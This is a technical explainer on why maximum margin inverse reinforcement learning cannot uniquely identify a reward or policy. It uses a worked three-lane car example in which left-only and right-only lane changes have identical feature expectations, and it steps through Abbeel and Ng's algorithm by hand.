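# Why maximum margin inverse reinforcement learning cannot identify a unique reward or policy: the left and right lane-change example

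## Background: inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from its observed behaviour. The agent may be a driver, an animal or a machine, and its goals are expressed as a reward function, which assigns each situation a number for how good it is from the agent's point of view. One family of methods, called maximum margin methods, selects a reward function under which the observed behaviour scores higher than the alternatives by the widest possible margin. These methods compare behaviours by how often a few chosen properties occur. That comparison can leave open which reward the agent has, and even which behaviour it follows. For example, the chosen properties can occur equally often for a car that makes only left lane changes and one that makes only right lane changes.

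### States, actions and policies

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of decisions made one step at a time. For a car on a motorway, a *state* describes the situation at one moment, including the car's lane, its speed and the positions of nearby vehicles. An *action* is what the driver does next, such as braking, accelerating or changing lane. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. The next state is uncertain because other drivers are unpredictable.

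A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. For example, part of a driving policy might be to brake with probability 1 whenever the gap ahead is below 30 metres.

The reward function R gives every state a number. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at each of three successive steps, starting now, adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The *value* of a policy is the total discounted reward it yields on average. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher value, and several policies may tie for optimal.

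Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and computes an optimal policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy, or more often from a finite set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and infers a reward that explains the behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging into a congested freeway. To merge safely, the car needs a model of the driver already in the lane, and trajectories recorded at entry ramps provide evidence of how a typical driver trades safety against speed.

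### Why infer a reward at all

Copying an expert's behaviour is simpler than inferring a reward, but the copy covers only the situations in which someone observed the expert. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook due from Cambridge University Press, describe a robot that has to cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A robot that copies the expert may learn to turn right at one particular intersection, but it has no guidance at an intersection the expert never visited. A robot that has learned the expert's preference for higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can plan a route through new streets. The problem is greater in motorway driving, where, as Abbeel and Ng (2004) point out in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaying the expert's trajectory would not work because the traffic is different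 every time.

Stuart Russell, who posed the problem in 1998, argued more generally that a reward transfers to new conditions better than a policy does. As Arora and Doshi report his argument, even a small change in the environment, such as more noise in the outcomes of actions, can make a learned policy useless while the reward stays valid. Abbeel and Ng describe the reward as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", though they present this as a presupposition of the whole field rather than a demonstrated result.

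Inferring a reward from behaviour is also useful in practice because the right reward can be hard to write down. A good driver balances following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng say they can drive competently, but they did not believe they could specify the right weights for these factors. Engineers who try usually adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

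Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, name two uses for an inferred reward. One is apprenticeship, where a machine learns a skill from an expert. The other is finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. A wrong reward is good enough for apprenticeship if it produces good driving, but finding out what a driver cares about requires the right reward.

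### Rewards built from features

A reward function with a separate number for every state has far too many unknowns to estimate from a few demonstrations. Most methods therefore describe each state by a short list of *features*, measured properties such as "the car is in the middle lane". A binary feature is 1 when the property holds and 0 when it does not. Writing φ(s) for the list of feature values in state s, the reward is a weighted sum:

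R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The vector w holds the *reward weights*, and the *span* of the features is the set of all rewards that some choice of w can produce. The exact theory does not cover a driver whose true reward lies outside the span. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward differs from a weighted sum of the features by small errors, the learner's loss of performance is at most proportional to the largest error.

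A linear reward leads to a very convenient formula for value, in three lines:

1. V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)], which is the definition of the value of policy π, with E for the average over everything that chance may bring.
2. V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)], after putting in the weighted sum for R.
3. V(π) = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π), because w is the same at every step and can come outside the sum and the average.

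The vector μ(π) holds the policy's *feature expectations*, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature when the car follows that policy. The expected discounted reward depends on the policy only through μ and on the driver's preferences only through w.

For example, a driver on a single-lane road comes up behind a slower van. The first feature is 1 when the car is at the speed limit, and the second is 1 when the car is too close to the vehicle ahead. There are three moments, and γ is 0.9. Whatever the driver does next, the car starts at the limit with a clear gap. A driver who *pushes on* stays at the limit throughout and is too close at the second and third moments, so μ = (1 + 0.9 + 0.81, 0.9 + 0.81) = (2.71, 1.71). A driver who *hangs back* slows down after the first moment and never gets too close, so μ = (1, 0).

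With weights w = (0.6, −0.4), pushing on has value 0.6 × 2.71 − 0.4 × 1.71 = 0.942 and hanging back has value 0.6, so pushing on is better. With w = (0.4, −0.6), the values are 0.058 and 0.4, so hanging back is better.

The formula is also why so many methods try to match feature expectations. If a learner's μ is within ε of the expert's, and the length of w is at most 1, then the two values differ by at most ε. This holds for every such w, including the expert's own, which the learner never sees. Abbeel and Ng base their performance guarantee on this fact, and they state that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the true reward.

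### Two failures of uniqueness

The reward represents the driver's preferences and determines which policies are optimal. The driver follows one of these policies, which together with the environment determines the *state-action frequencies*, or how often, with discounting, the driver takes each action in each state. The feature expectations, μ, are a linear summary of those frequencies. An observer who has only μ must infer the policy and then the reward, and neither inference has a unique answer. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) state that each policy can be optimal for many rewards and that many policies lead to the same feature counts. It helps to name these two problems separately because solving one does not necessarily solve the other.

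*Reward ambiguity* means that many rewards make the same policy optimal. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere (w = 0), so the value w·μ is zero for every policy and every policy is optimal, including pushing on, hanging back and driving straight into the van. Rescaling is a milder case. Multiplying w by any positive number multiplies every value by that number and preserves the ranking of policies, so w and 2w lead to the same optimal behaviour. Adding a constant to the reward in every state also preserves the ranking, since here it changes every policy's value by 2.71 times the constant.

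Fixing the scale and ruling out zero still leaves many possible rewards. On the single-lane road, pushing on exceeds hanging back by 1.71 in both features, so it is the better policy whenever w₁ + w₂ is positive. The weights (0.6, −0.4) and (−0.2, 0.8) both meet this condition, and neither is a rescaled version of the other. The first set describes a driver who likes speed and puts up with being too close, while the second describes one who dislikes speed and enjoys tailgating. Under the second set, pushing on has a value of 0.826 and hanging back has a value of −0.2. Ng and Russell called the existence of many such rewards "degeneracy" and proposed choosing the one that most clearly separates the observed policy from the others, which led to the search for a margin.

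*Policy ambiguity* means that many policies have the same μ. Suppose the road widens to two lanes, so the driver can also *overtake*, staying at the speed limit and never getting too close to the van, or *crawl*, slowing down but following the van too closely.

| Policy | μ (at the limit, too close) | Value with w = (0.6, −0.4) | Value with w = (−0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push on | (2.71, 1.71) | 0.942 | 0.826 |
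| Hang back | (1, 0) | 0.600 | −0.200 |
| Overtake | (2.71, 0) | 1.626 | −0.542 |
| Crawl | (1, 1.71) | −0.084 | 1.168 |

A *mixed policy* picks one of several policies at random at the start and follows it to the end, and its μ is the average of theirs, weighted by the probabilities. A driver who tosses a fair coin between pushing on and hanging back has μ = (1.855, 0.855), and so does one who tosses a fair coin between overtaking and crawling. The first driver is too close only when fast and the second only when slow, but their μ is the same because the totals include how often each property held, but not which properties held together.

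The two drivers have equal μ, so they have equal w·μ for every choice of w. Even an observer who knew the true weights could not tell from μ which mixture the driver was using. Complete knowledge of the policy would also still be consistent with many rewards. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that different behaviours may optimise the same reward, so a reward may not determine a unique policy.

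### Identifiability

A quantity is *identifiable* when the data determine it uniquely, possibly up to changes declared harmless, such as rescaling the reward or adding a constant to it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe the lack of identifiability using the *feasible reward set*. For an expert who acts optimally, this is the set of all rewards under which no policy has a higher value than the expert's. If the set contains anything besides the true reward, the reward is only partially identifiable. For the driver who continues along the single-lane road, the feasible set within the span is every w with w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0, which is half of the plane.

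How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. To imitate the driver on the same single-lane road, (0.6, −0.4) and (−0.2, 0.8) serve equally well, since pushing on is optimal under both. On the two-lane road, overtaking is best under (0.6, −0.4) and crawling is best under (−0.2, 0.8). If the driver's real weights were (−0.2, 0.8), a planner using (0.6, −0.4) would overtake and fall short of the best available value by 1.71. An arbitrary choice from the feasible set does harm when the reward is transferred to new conditions, and such transfer was the main argument for inferring a reward.

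Lazzati and Metelli observe that most existing methods make such an arbitrary choice and treat it as correct. They propose picking the option whose worst loss over the whole feasible set is smallest. With only those two candidate rewards and the four policies in the table, that option is pushing on, whose worst loss is 0.684.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* objects that the zero reward example has misled people into thinking that rewards are never identifiable, whatever the model of the expert. Maximum entropy models assume that the expert randomises in a specific way that depends on the reward, so a constant reward no longer explains every behaviour. Even in these models, the reward is not unique. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a result that each policy is compatible with a whole family of rewards, one for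 every choice of a function of state and time. This freedom is closely related to reward shaping.

Current teaching and research still start from the same difficulty. Gammelli and colleagues' October 2026 draft calls the problem "inherently ill-posed", gives w = 0 as the trivial solution, and introduces the maximum margin and maximum entropy methods as ways to add enough structure to choose among the other solutions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) studies the feasible reward set for several imperfect demonstrators and proves that the set shrinks, but still needs separate strategies for the remaining ambiguity.

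## Two cars with the same lane-change frequency

The standard illustration of policy ambiguity comes from Exercise 18.3 in the *Imitation Learning* chapter of the textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022). Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray ask for a case where maximum margin inverse reinforcement learning does not uniquely define an optimal policy. In their solution, they explain that the method extracts binary features from the expert's data and looks for a reward whose optimal policy produces those features as often as the expert does, but more than one policy may do this. For example, a self-driving car that changes lanes only to the left could change lanes as often as one that changes lanes only to the right.

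The solution does not specify the road, the reward or any feature besides lane changes. Whether the two cars really tie, and what an observer can still learn about them, depends on these details.

### The lane-change car

A motorway has three lanes. The car starts in the middle lane behind a slow lorry, the outer lanes are clear, and the driver makes three decisions, with γ = 0.9. From the middle lane the driver can stay, move left or move right, and from an outer lane the driver can stay or move back to the middle. Every manoeuvre succeeds. A car that makes only left changes can make just one, because it is then in the leftmost lane.

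There are two binary features, which depend on the action as well as the state. The first equals 1 when the car changes lane, and the second equals 1 when the car is in the middle lane after the action. The *left car* moves left at the first decision and stays there, so its features at the three steps are (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 0), and μ = (1, 0). The *right car* moves right at the first decision and stays there. Its features match the left car's at every step, so its μ is also (1, 0).

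The car can follow 17 routes in three decisions, but these routes give only eight different values of μ. In the table, "leave" means moving to either outer lane and "return" means moving back to the middle.

| Three decisions | Number of routes | μ (changes lane, in the middle) | Value with w = (−0.2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, stay, stay | 1 | (0, 2.71) | −2.710 |
| Stay, stay, leave | 2 | (0.81, 1.90) | −2.062 |
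| Stay, leave, stay | 2 | (0.90, 1.00) | −1.180 |
| Stay, leave, return | 2 | (1.71, 1.81) | −2.152 |
| Leave, stay, stay | 2 | (1.00, 0) | −0.200 |
| Leave, stay, return | 2 | (1.81, 0.81) | −1.172 |
| Leave, return, stay | 2 | (1.90, 1.71) | −2.090 |
| Leave, return, leave | 4 | (2.71, 0.90) | −1.442 |

Suppose the driver's true weights are (−0.2, −1), a small penalty for each lane change and a larger one for each moment behind the lorry. The left car and the right car then both achieve the best possible value, −0.2. Their values are equal under any other weights w too, because the difference between them is w₁(1 − 1) + w₂(0 − 0) = 0. A margin is the amount by which the expert's value exceeds that of the best rival, so if the left car is the expert and the right car is among the rivals, the margin cannot be above zero.

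### Which rewards explain the left car

An observer who sees the left car may also want to know why the driver left the middle lane. The candidates are all the weights under which no route has a higher value than the left car's. If the weight on feature 2 is −1, the left car's value is simply w₁, and two comparisons set the limits:

1. Staying behind the lorry throughout has value −2.71, so w₁ must be at least −2.71.
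2. Changing lane at every step has value 2.71w₁ − 0.9. The left car does at least as well if w₁ ≥ 2.71w₁ − 0.9, which means w₁ ≤ 0.9/1.71, or about 0.526.

The other routes give looser limits, so any lane-change weight from −2.71 to about 0.526 is feasible. If the weight on feature 2 is zero, the same two comparisons force w₁ to be zero, and if it is positive, no value of w₁ satisfies both. The feasible reward set within the span is therefore a wedge made up of the weights just found, their positive multiples, and the zero reward. It covers about 27% of the directions in the plane.

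So the observer learns that the driver dislikes the middle lane, where the lorry is, unless the reward is zero everywhere. But the observer does not learn whether the driver dislikes changing lanes. If w₁ = −2, the driver strongly dislikes changing lanes but does it once to get away from the lorry. If w₁ = 0.5, the driver enjoys changing lanes, but not enough to go back into the middle lane for another change.

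*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three sources of ambiguity, and the wedge contains all of them. The first is a constant reward, which can only be zero in this span. The second is rescaled weights. The third is rewards that differ in more than scale, such as (−2, −1) and (0.5, −1).

Requiring feature expectations to match does not narrow the wedge. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) frames the problem as finding weights whose optimal policy has the same expected feature counts as the expert. Every w strictly inside the wedge meets this requirement, because every policy optimal under it has the expert's μ = (1, 0).

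The choice of weights within the wedge can still affect behaviour. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) points out that some differences between rewards change the optimal policy, but perhaps only in states the demonstrations never reach. The left car is never in the middle lane with one decision remaining. In that state, leaving has value w₁ and staying has value −1, so a driver with w₁ = −0.2 would leave and one with w₁ = −2 would stay. A planner that used (−2, −1) for a driver whose real weights were (−0.2, −1) would stay behind the lorry and lose 0.8 relative to leaving.

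### Why mirror images always tie

The two cars tie because the road and the features share a left-right symmetry, so the tie does not depend on the particular numbers. Let g be the operation that swaps the left lane with the right lane and "move left" with "move right", and leaves the middle lane and "stay" unchanged. *Reflex* (Zhen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a symmetry of a decision process by requiring that the mirrored action in the mirrored state lead to the mirrored next state with the same probability, P(gs′ | gs, ga) = P(s′ | s, a), and earn the same reward.

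For feature expectations, the second condition becomes φ(gs, ga) = φ(s, a), which means that the features do not register the swap. The start must also be its own mirror image, as the middle lane is. The tie then follows in four steps:

1. Take any policy π and define its mirror image, which takes action ga in state gs as often as π takes a in s.
2. Each route under π has a mirrored route that is equally probable under the mirrored policy, because the start and the transitions are symmetric.
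3. The two routes have the same features at every step.
4. Averaging over routes gives the same μ for both policies.

A policy and its mirror image therefore have the same feature expectations, even when they are different policies. Any weighted sum of these features is a symmetric reward, so if one of the two policies is optimal, the other is too.

Zhen and colleagues prove that a state and its mirror image have the same optimal value, and so do an action and its mirrored action. In the middle lane, this means that moving left and moving right are equally good. They also prove that some optimal policy is its own mirror image. For the lane-change car, such a policy must choose left and right with equal probability at the first decision. Any other probability of going left is equally optimal and also has μ = (1, 0), so the matching policies form a continuous range. The maximum entropy method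 would pick the equal-probability policy from this range.

Such symmetries are common in control problems. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) uses CartPole, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, as an example of reflection symmetry. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023) describes a robot that throws a ball with its left hand. If the symmetry is exact, the mirrored throw is optimal when the ball starts in the right hand. Both papers treat symmetry as useful because a learner can reuse experience from one side on the other, but the same symmetry removes the evidence needed to infer which side a driver prefers.

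A real motorway is rarely symmetric, since traffic laws usually favour overtaking on one side and the outer lanes move at different speeds. The tie breaks if such differences affect the transitions or the features. Suppose traffic in the left lane blocks one in ten attempts to move there, a blocked driver tries again at the next decision, and feature 1 counts only completed changes. The left car's μ is then about (0.988, 0.110), while the right car's is still (1, 0). The tie remains if a difference affects neither the transitions nor the features, as with a driver's habit of going left.

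### Ties without a mirror

Policies can also tie when no symmetry relates them, because μ contains far fewer numbers than a policy does. Some of the information is already missing from the state-action frequencies. A deterministic policy for the lane-change car specifies an action for each lane at each decision. There are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations per decision, so there are 12³ = 1,728 policies over three decisions, but they produce only 17 routes. The left car's route comes from 144 policies, which differ only in what they specify for situations the car never meets, such as being in the right lane.

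*Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) treats such policies as equivalent because their state-action frequencies are identical. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that these frequencies determine a policy in the states it visits and leave it arbitrary elsewhere. In each state the car visits, the probability of an action is that action's frequency divided by the state's total frequency.

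Converting the frequencies to μ loses more information. With |S| states and |A| actions in each, there are |S||A| state-action frequencies. For each state, the frequency of being there must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted frequency of arriving there. These |S| equations leave the frequencies with |S|(|A| − 1) degrees of freedom, as Karwowski and colleagues prove. In their smallest example, with two states and two actions, the four frequencies lie in a two-dimensional set.

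Matching k features adds at most k more equations, so at least |S|(|A| − 1) − k degrees of freedom remain. In the lane-change example, each lane at each decision is a separate state, and the car can reach seven states. Three are in the middle lane, with three actions each, and four are in outer lanes, with two actions each. This gives 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10 degrees of freedom. Matching two features removes at most two, so at least eight remain.

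To prove that other policies match, this count also requires all the frequencies to be positive, meaning that the driver takes every available action in every state some of the time. Some frequencies can then rise slightly and others fall without any becoming negative, and each such adjustment gives a different policy with the same μ. If some frequencies are zero, the adjustment may need to make one negative, which no policy can do. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) assumes that every state has positive frequency under every policy, which makes policies and frequencies correspond one to one. This holds, for example, if γ is below 1 and the process can start in any state. Under this assumption, any policy that gives every action some probability has only positive frequencies.

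The left car does not meet the condition, since it never enters the right lane. No driver who always takes the same action in each state meets it, and for such a driver the match can be unique. *Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) shows that the achievable feature vectors are exactly the averages of the feature vectors of deterministic policies. For the lane-change car, the achievable vectors fill a quadrilateral with corners at (0, 2.71), (1, 0), (2.71, 0.9) and (1.9, 1.71). An average that includes any other vector cannot equal a corner, so a policy can match a corner only if every route it takes has that corner's feature vector.

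The corner (0, 2.71) corresponds to only one route, which stays behind the lorry, so an observer with μ = (0, 2.71) knows exactly what the car did, despite the eight degrees of freedom. The corner (1, 0) corresponds to two routes. An observer with that μ knows that the car left the middle lane at once and stayed out, but not whether it went left or right. All the policy ambiguity on the left car's road therefore comes from the mirror symmetry.

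Ties also occur away from the corners. One driver waits for one decision, moves left, and then returns, which gives μ = (1.71, 1.81). With probability 0.9, a second driver moves left at once, returns and stays, and with probability 0.1 never leaves the middle lane. This driver's μ is 0.9 × (1.9, 1.71) + 0.1 × (0, 2.71), which is also (1.71, 1.81). The two are tied because, with γ = 0.9, a manoeuvre that always happens one step later adds as much to the total as one that happens now with probability 0.9. The tie does not depend on direction, since both drivers leave the middle lane only to the left.

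### What the recordings contain

The recorded trajectories show which way the car went. A recording of the left car lists "middle lane, move left", then "left lane, stay" twice. The direction is lost only when the observer replaces the recordings with their average features. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defends this replacement by arguing that the expected feature count "effectively summarizes the behavior of the expert" because it shows which features the expert visits often. For the lane-change car, the averages capture lane changes and time in the middle lane but omit direction, which neither feature measures.

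An observer who keeps the recordings can tell from them which way the car moved. The simplest method in *Imitation Learning* is behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions state by state. With separate probabilities for each state, it divides the number of times the expert took an action in a state by the number of times the expert was there. Ten recordings of the left car give a probability of 10/10 for moving left at the start. However, knowing the direction does not narrow the feasible values of w₁ and w₂ in the reward, because each inequality that produced the wedge depends on the routes only through μ.

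Losing the direction does no harm if the driver's reward is a weighted sum of the two features, because policies with equal μ earn equal reward. But suppose the driver also gains 0.5 for each moment in the left lane, perhaps because the exit is on that side. The left car then earns 0.5 × 2.71 = 1.355 more than the right car. A learner that imitated the left car by going right would match μ perfectly but earn 1.355 less reward.

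### Separate features for left and right

The obvious fix is to split feature 1 into "moves left" and "moves right". With "in the middle lane" as the last feature, the left car has μ = (1, 0, 0) and the right car has μ = (0, 1, 0). The mirror operation swaps the first two features, so the symmetry argument no longer applies. Zero time in the middle lane means the car leaves at once and stays out, and the first two features give the direction. Only the left car's route therefore has μ = (1, 0, 0), and a learner that matches those values has to go left.

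From the left car, the observer learns only that the driver does not prefer moving right to moving left, and cannot tell why the driver went left. If the weights on moving left and on being in the middle are −0.2 and −1, the left car's behavior is optimal for any weight on moving right of −0.2 or lower. The driver could be indifferent and have happened to go left, with a weight of exactly −0.2, or could strongly dislike moving right, with a weight of −5.

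Splitting the feature also allows rewards that the original features could not express. The weights (10, −10, −1) describe a driver who loves moving left and hates moving right. Under these weights, the left car has value 10, and the best alternative, moving left, returning and moving left again, has value 10 − 9 + 8.1 − 0.9 = 8.2. With the single lane-change feature and the same weight of −1 on the middle lane, the weight on changing lanes could not exceed 0.526. The extra feature therefore leaves fewer matching policies but more rewards for the observer to consider.

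Different policies can still have the same μ after the split. The driver who waits before moving left and returning now has μ = (0.9, 0.81, 1.81), and so does the driver who makes the same moves immediately with probability 0.9. Distinguishing them requires a feature that depends on timing. With one feature for each state-action pair, μ lists every state-action frequency and determines the policy in every state the car visits. But the reward then has a separate unknown for each pair, which is the problem that features were supposed to avoid.

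### Features that are not binary

Exercise 18.4 in the same chapter concerns features with values other than 0 and 1. The solution in *Imitation Learning* gives two difficulties, of which scale is the simpler. If some features take larger values than others, the learner gains more by matching the larger ones. Suppose one feature is speed in kilometres per hour. A constant error of 1 km/h over three steps changes μ by 2.71. The distance between the left car's (1, 0) and the (0, 2.71) of a car that never leaves the lorry is 2.89. A learner that tries to get close to the expert's μ would therefore treat a trivial error in speed as almost as serious as failing to leave the middle lane.

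Scaling all features to between 0 and 1 does not remove the other difficulty. A policy that always produces a feature value of 0.5 has the same feature expectation as one that produces 0 half the time and 1 half the time. For example, suppose the feature for lane position is 0 in the left lane, 0.5 in the middle and 1 in the right lane. A car that stays behind the lorry in the middle lane has a total of 0.5 × 2.71 = 1.355. A car that tosses a fair coin at the start, and then leaves to the left or to the right for good, has a total of either 0 or 2.71, which also averages 1.355, even though this car never stays behind the lorry.

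The textbook's remedy is to replace a continuous feature with several binary ones that approximate it. With one binary feature per lane (left, middle, right), the car that stays in the middle lane has μ = (0, 2.71, 0), and the car that tosses a coin has μ = (1.355, 0, 1.355).

Another approach compares more than averages. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) aims to reproduce the whole distribution of total reward across the expert's trajectories. When the reward is an unknown weighted sum of known features, the method treats each feature as a separate reward. On the lane-position feature, this would separate the two cars, since one has a total of 1.355 on every drive and the other never does. On the original two features, it would not separate the left car from the right car, because both have totals of exactly (1, 0) on every drive, so their distributions are identical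 too.

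## The maximum margin algorithm applied to the lane-change car

An observer who has only μ cannot tell the left car from the right car, and many rewards explain either car's behavior. A learning algorithm still has to return a policy, and which one it returns depends on its steps. The textbook exercise is based on Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which is short enough to run by hand on the lane-change car.

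### Margins between actions

Ng and Russell had already proposed a margin in 2000, for an observer who knows the expert's whole policy. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write it as an optimisation problem. Each state has its own reward, between −r_max and r_max. In each state, the method subtracts the value of the best other action from the value of the expert's action, and it adds up these gaps over all states. Among the rewards that make the expert's policy optimal, it then finds the one that maximises this total minus λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values. A constant reward makes the expert's policy optimal, but all its gaps are zero, so any reward with positive gaps scores higher when λ is small. If λ is too large, the method returns a reward of zero in every state.

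In an endless version of the three-lane road, with one reward per lane between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and no penalty, the expert moves from the middle lane to the left lane and stays there. The method needs the whole policy, including what the expert would do in the right lane. If the expert would return to the middle, the method assigns rewards of 1 to the left lane, −1 to the middle and −1 to the right. If the expert would stay in the right lane, any right-lane reward from 0.8 to 1 does equally well. The inferred right-lane reward therefore depends on behaviour that no recording of the left car contains.

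The algorithm can work well when the whole policy is available. On a 16 by 16 grid, Zhu and colleagues recovered a reward whose cosine similarity to the true one was 0.85 (1 would be a perfect match up to scale). Its optimal actions agreed with the true ones in 94% of states. The constraints keep the expert's policy optimal under the recovered reward, so apart from rounding errors, the other 6% must be states where actions tie for best.

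### Margins between policies

Abbeel and Ng compare whole policies instead of single actions, so they need only the expert's feature expectations, μE, which they estimate by averaging over recordings. They also assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities, or can simulate them, and has a planner that computes an optimal policy for any given reward. Their features can take any value from 0 to 1. The restriction to binary features comes from *Imitation Learning*. The algorithm has five steps:

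1. Pick any policy and compute its μ. This policy starts a list.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, that give the largest margin t for which w·μE ≥ w·μ + t holds for every policy on the list.
3. If t is at most a chosen tolerance ε, go to step 5.
4. Compute an optimal policy for the reward w·φ, add it to the list with its μ, and return to step 2.
5. Find the mixed policy, built from the list, whose μ is closest to μE.

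Without the limit on the length of w, the margin could grow without bound, because doubling w doubles it. The limit involves squares of the weights, so step 2 is a quadratic program, whereas Ng and Russell's problem is a linear program. Step 2 is also the problem that a support vector machine solves, which is a classifier that separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap. Here one group contains only μE and the other contains the μ of every policy on the list. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary between them.

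The margin in step 2 is measured against the policies found so far. It starts wide because the list contains only one arbitrary policy, and it shrinks as the planner adds stronger ones. In a successful run, it ends close to zero.

Instead of step 5, a designer can inspect the policies on the list and pick one, as Abbeel and Ng did in their driving experiment. With k features, at most k + 1 policies from the list are needed to form the closest mixture, so the designer never has to inspect more than that.

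### A run with two features

The expert is the left car, with μE = (1, 0), and the driver's true weights are (−0.2, −1). Let the starting policy be "stay", which never leaves the lorry and has μ = (0, 2.71).

With one rival on the list, the margin is largest when w points along the vector from the rival's μ to the expert's. That vector is (1, −2.71), and its length is 2.889. Dividing by the length gives w = (0.346, −0.938), and the margin equals the length, 2.889.

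The planner now looks for the best route under these weights. Leaving the middle lane at once and staying out has value 0.346. The next best option, changing lane at every step, has value 0.094. Left and right tie at 0.346, so the choice between them depends on an implementation detail, such as the order in which the software lists the actions. Suppose the planner returns the car that moves right.

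In the second round, the right car's μ equals μE, so its constraint is 0 ≥ t whatever the weights are. The largest possible margin is therefore zero, and the algorithm stops. The closest mixture puts probability 1 on the right car. Its distance from μE is zero, the best possible result by the algorithm's own measure, but the learner drives in the opposite direction from the expert. Inspecting the list of policies manually would not help, since it contains only "stay" and the right car.

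The learned lane-change weight has the wrong sign. The driver dislikes changing lanes, with a true weight of −0.2, but the learned weight is +0.346. It is positive because the expert changes lane more often than the starting policy does, and the first round compares the expert only with that policy. Suppose the run starts instead from a car that changes lane at every step, with μ = (2.71, 0.9). The first weights are then (−0.885, −0.466), leaving at once is again optimal, and the algorithm again stops with a perfect match. The lane-change weight is now negative, although the expert and the features are the same. Both weight vectors lie inside the wedge of feasible weights, and which one the algorithm returns depends on the starting policy, which Abbeel and Ng pick at random in step 1.

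The wrong sign does no harm on this road, but it would on a two-lane road with no middle lane, where the second feature is always zero. There, a planner using (0.346, −0.938) would change lane at every step, for a discounted total of 2.71 lane changes, whereas the real driver would never change lane. Under the driver's own weights, the planner's return would be 0.2 × 2.71 = 0.542 lower than the driver's.

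The version of the algorithm in Gammelli and colleagues' textbook returns the best-matching policy together with the weights from the final round. In the final round of this run, any w of length at most 1 with w₁ ≥ 2.71w₂ reaches the maximum margin of zero. Half of the allowed weights meet this condition, including w = 0 and w = (1, 0). Under (1, 0), the best route changes lane at every step, so the returned weights might not favour the returned policy. Abbeel and Ng avoid this problem in their driving results by reporting the weights that generated the chosen policy.

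### A run with the lane-change feature alone

The textbook exercise mentions only lane changes. With that single feature, the left car has μE = 1 and "stay" has μ = 0.

1. The first round gives w = 1 and t = 1.
2. The planner gets a reward of 1 for each lane change, so it changes lane at every step, with μ = 2.71.
3. The second round has two constraints, w ≥ t and −1.71w ≥ t. A positive w makes the second bound negative, and a negative w does the same to the first, so the best choice is w = 0 with t = 0. The algorithm stops.
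4. The closest mixture solves 2.71p = 1, where p is the probability of changing lane at every step. This gives p = 0.369, and the car never changes lane with probability 0.631.

The match is again perfect, since the mixture averages exactly one discounted lane change. But the left car changes lane once on every drive, while this learner changes lane either three times or never. Most of the time it stays behind the lorry. Under the true weights, it scores 2.042 less than the left car. The whole difference comes from time spent in the middle lane, which the single feature does not measure.

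Gammelli and colleagues connect the outcome w = 0, t = 0 with experts who perform badly, for whom there may be no reward that makes the expert better than every rival. They recommend maximum margin planning, a later method that lets the learner violate some constraints for a penalty. In this run, however, the expert drives optimally under the true reward. The weight is zero because some rivals change lanes more often than the expert, who makes one early lane change, and others change lanes less often. If lane changes were all that mattered, the expert's behavior would be optimal only for a driver who is indifferent to them.

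### Equal features guarantee equal value

Abbeel and Ng promise performance close to the expert's, not the true weights. The proof needs the true reward to be w*·φ, for some unknown w* of length at most 1. If the learner's policy is π and the expert's is πE, then:

1. V(π) − V(πE) = w*·μ(π) − w*·μE = w*·(μ(π) − μE), because value is linear in μ.
2. The size of this product is at most the length of w* times the length of μ(π) − μE, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
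3. The first length is at most 1 and the second is at most ε, so the two values differ by at most ε.

When the algorithm stops, the final mixture is within ε of the expert. If it were farther away, weights pointing from the closest mixture towards μE would separate the expert from every policy on the list by more than ε. Step 2 would have found those weights, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

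Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016) show in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* that the distance between the two feature vectors equals the largest shortfall in value under any reward weights of length at most 1. A learner that minimises this distance therefore minimises its worst-case shortfall over these rewards.

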